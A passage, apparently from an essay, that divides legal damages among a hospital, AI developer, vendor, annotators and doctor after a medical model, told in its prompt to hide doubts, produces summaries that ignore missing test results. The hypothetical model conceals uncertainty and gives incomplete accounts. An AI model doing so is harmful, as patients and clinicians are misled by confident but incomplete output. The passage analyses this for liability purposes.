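But courts usually divide damages by fault as well as causation, and the arithmetic leaves out what each party should have known. Suppose the developer had tested the model only on complete records, the hospital had never tested its prompt, and the doctor could have seen the blank test result by opening another screen. A defensible division would assign 50% of the damages to the hospital, 35% to the developer and 15% to the doctor. The hospital bears the largest share because it knew its records had gaps, told the model to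 hide doubts, and could have removed the danger by deleting a line from its prompt. The vendor and annotators bear none because they faithfully followed someone else's instruction. Another judge could reasonably choose different figures, and new evidence should change them.

| New evidence | Who should bear more |
|---|---|
| The developer's tests had shown that the model ignored missing results | Developer |
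| The developer's manual warned customers not to suppress doubts | Hospital |
| The vendor had added "reject any answer that lists doubts" without asking | Vendor |
| A pharmacist among the annotators had complained that the instruction rewarded guessing | Whoever received the complaint and ignored it |
| The hospital had recorded two similar errors | Hospital |
| The hospital allowed doctors 90 seconds per summary | Hospital, instead of the doctor |
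| The doctor had dismissed a clear warning about the missing test | Doctor |

Under the original division, the hospital owes $200,000, the developer $140,000 and the doctor $60,000. The hospital would normally pay the doctor's share if it employs the doctor. If the developer has gone bankrupt, courts in some places would make the hospital pay the developer's share too, while in others the patient would be left $140,000 short. Under the EU's new rules, if the model counts as a defective product, the patient could claim the full compensation from the developer, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

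All of this assumes that the developer kept the labels. Without them, nobody could produce the first row of the table of test runs. The remaining evidence would show only that the hospital's prompt raised the errors from 50 to 300, so the hospital would look responsible for nearly everything. A developer could benefit from destroying its records, unless the court presumed a defect or drew some other conclusion against it.
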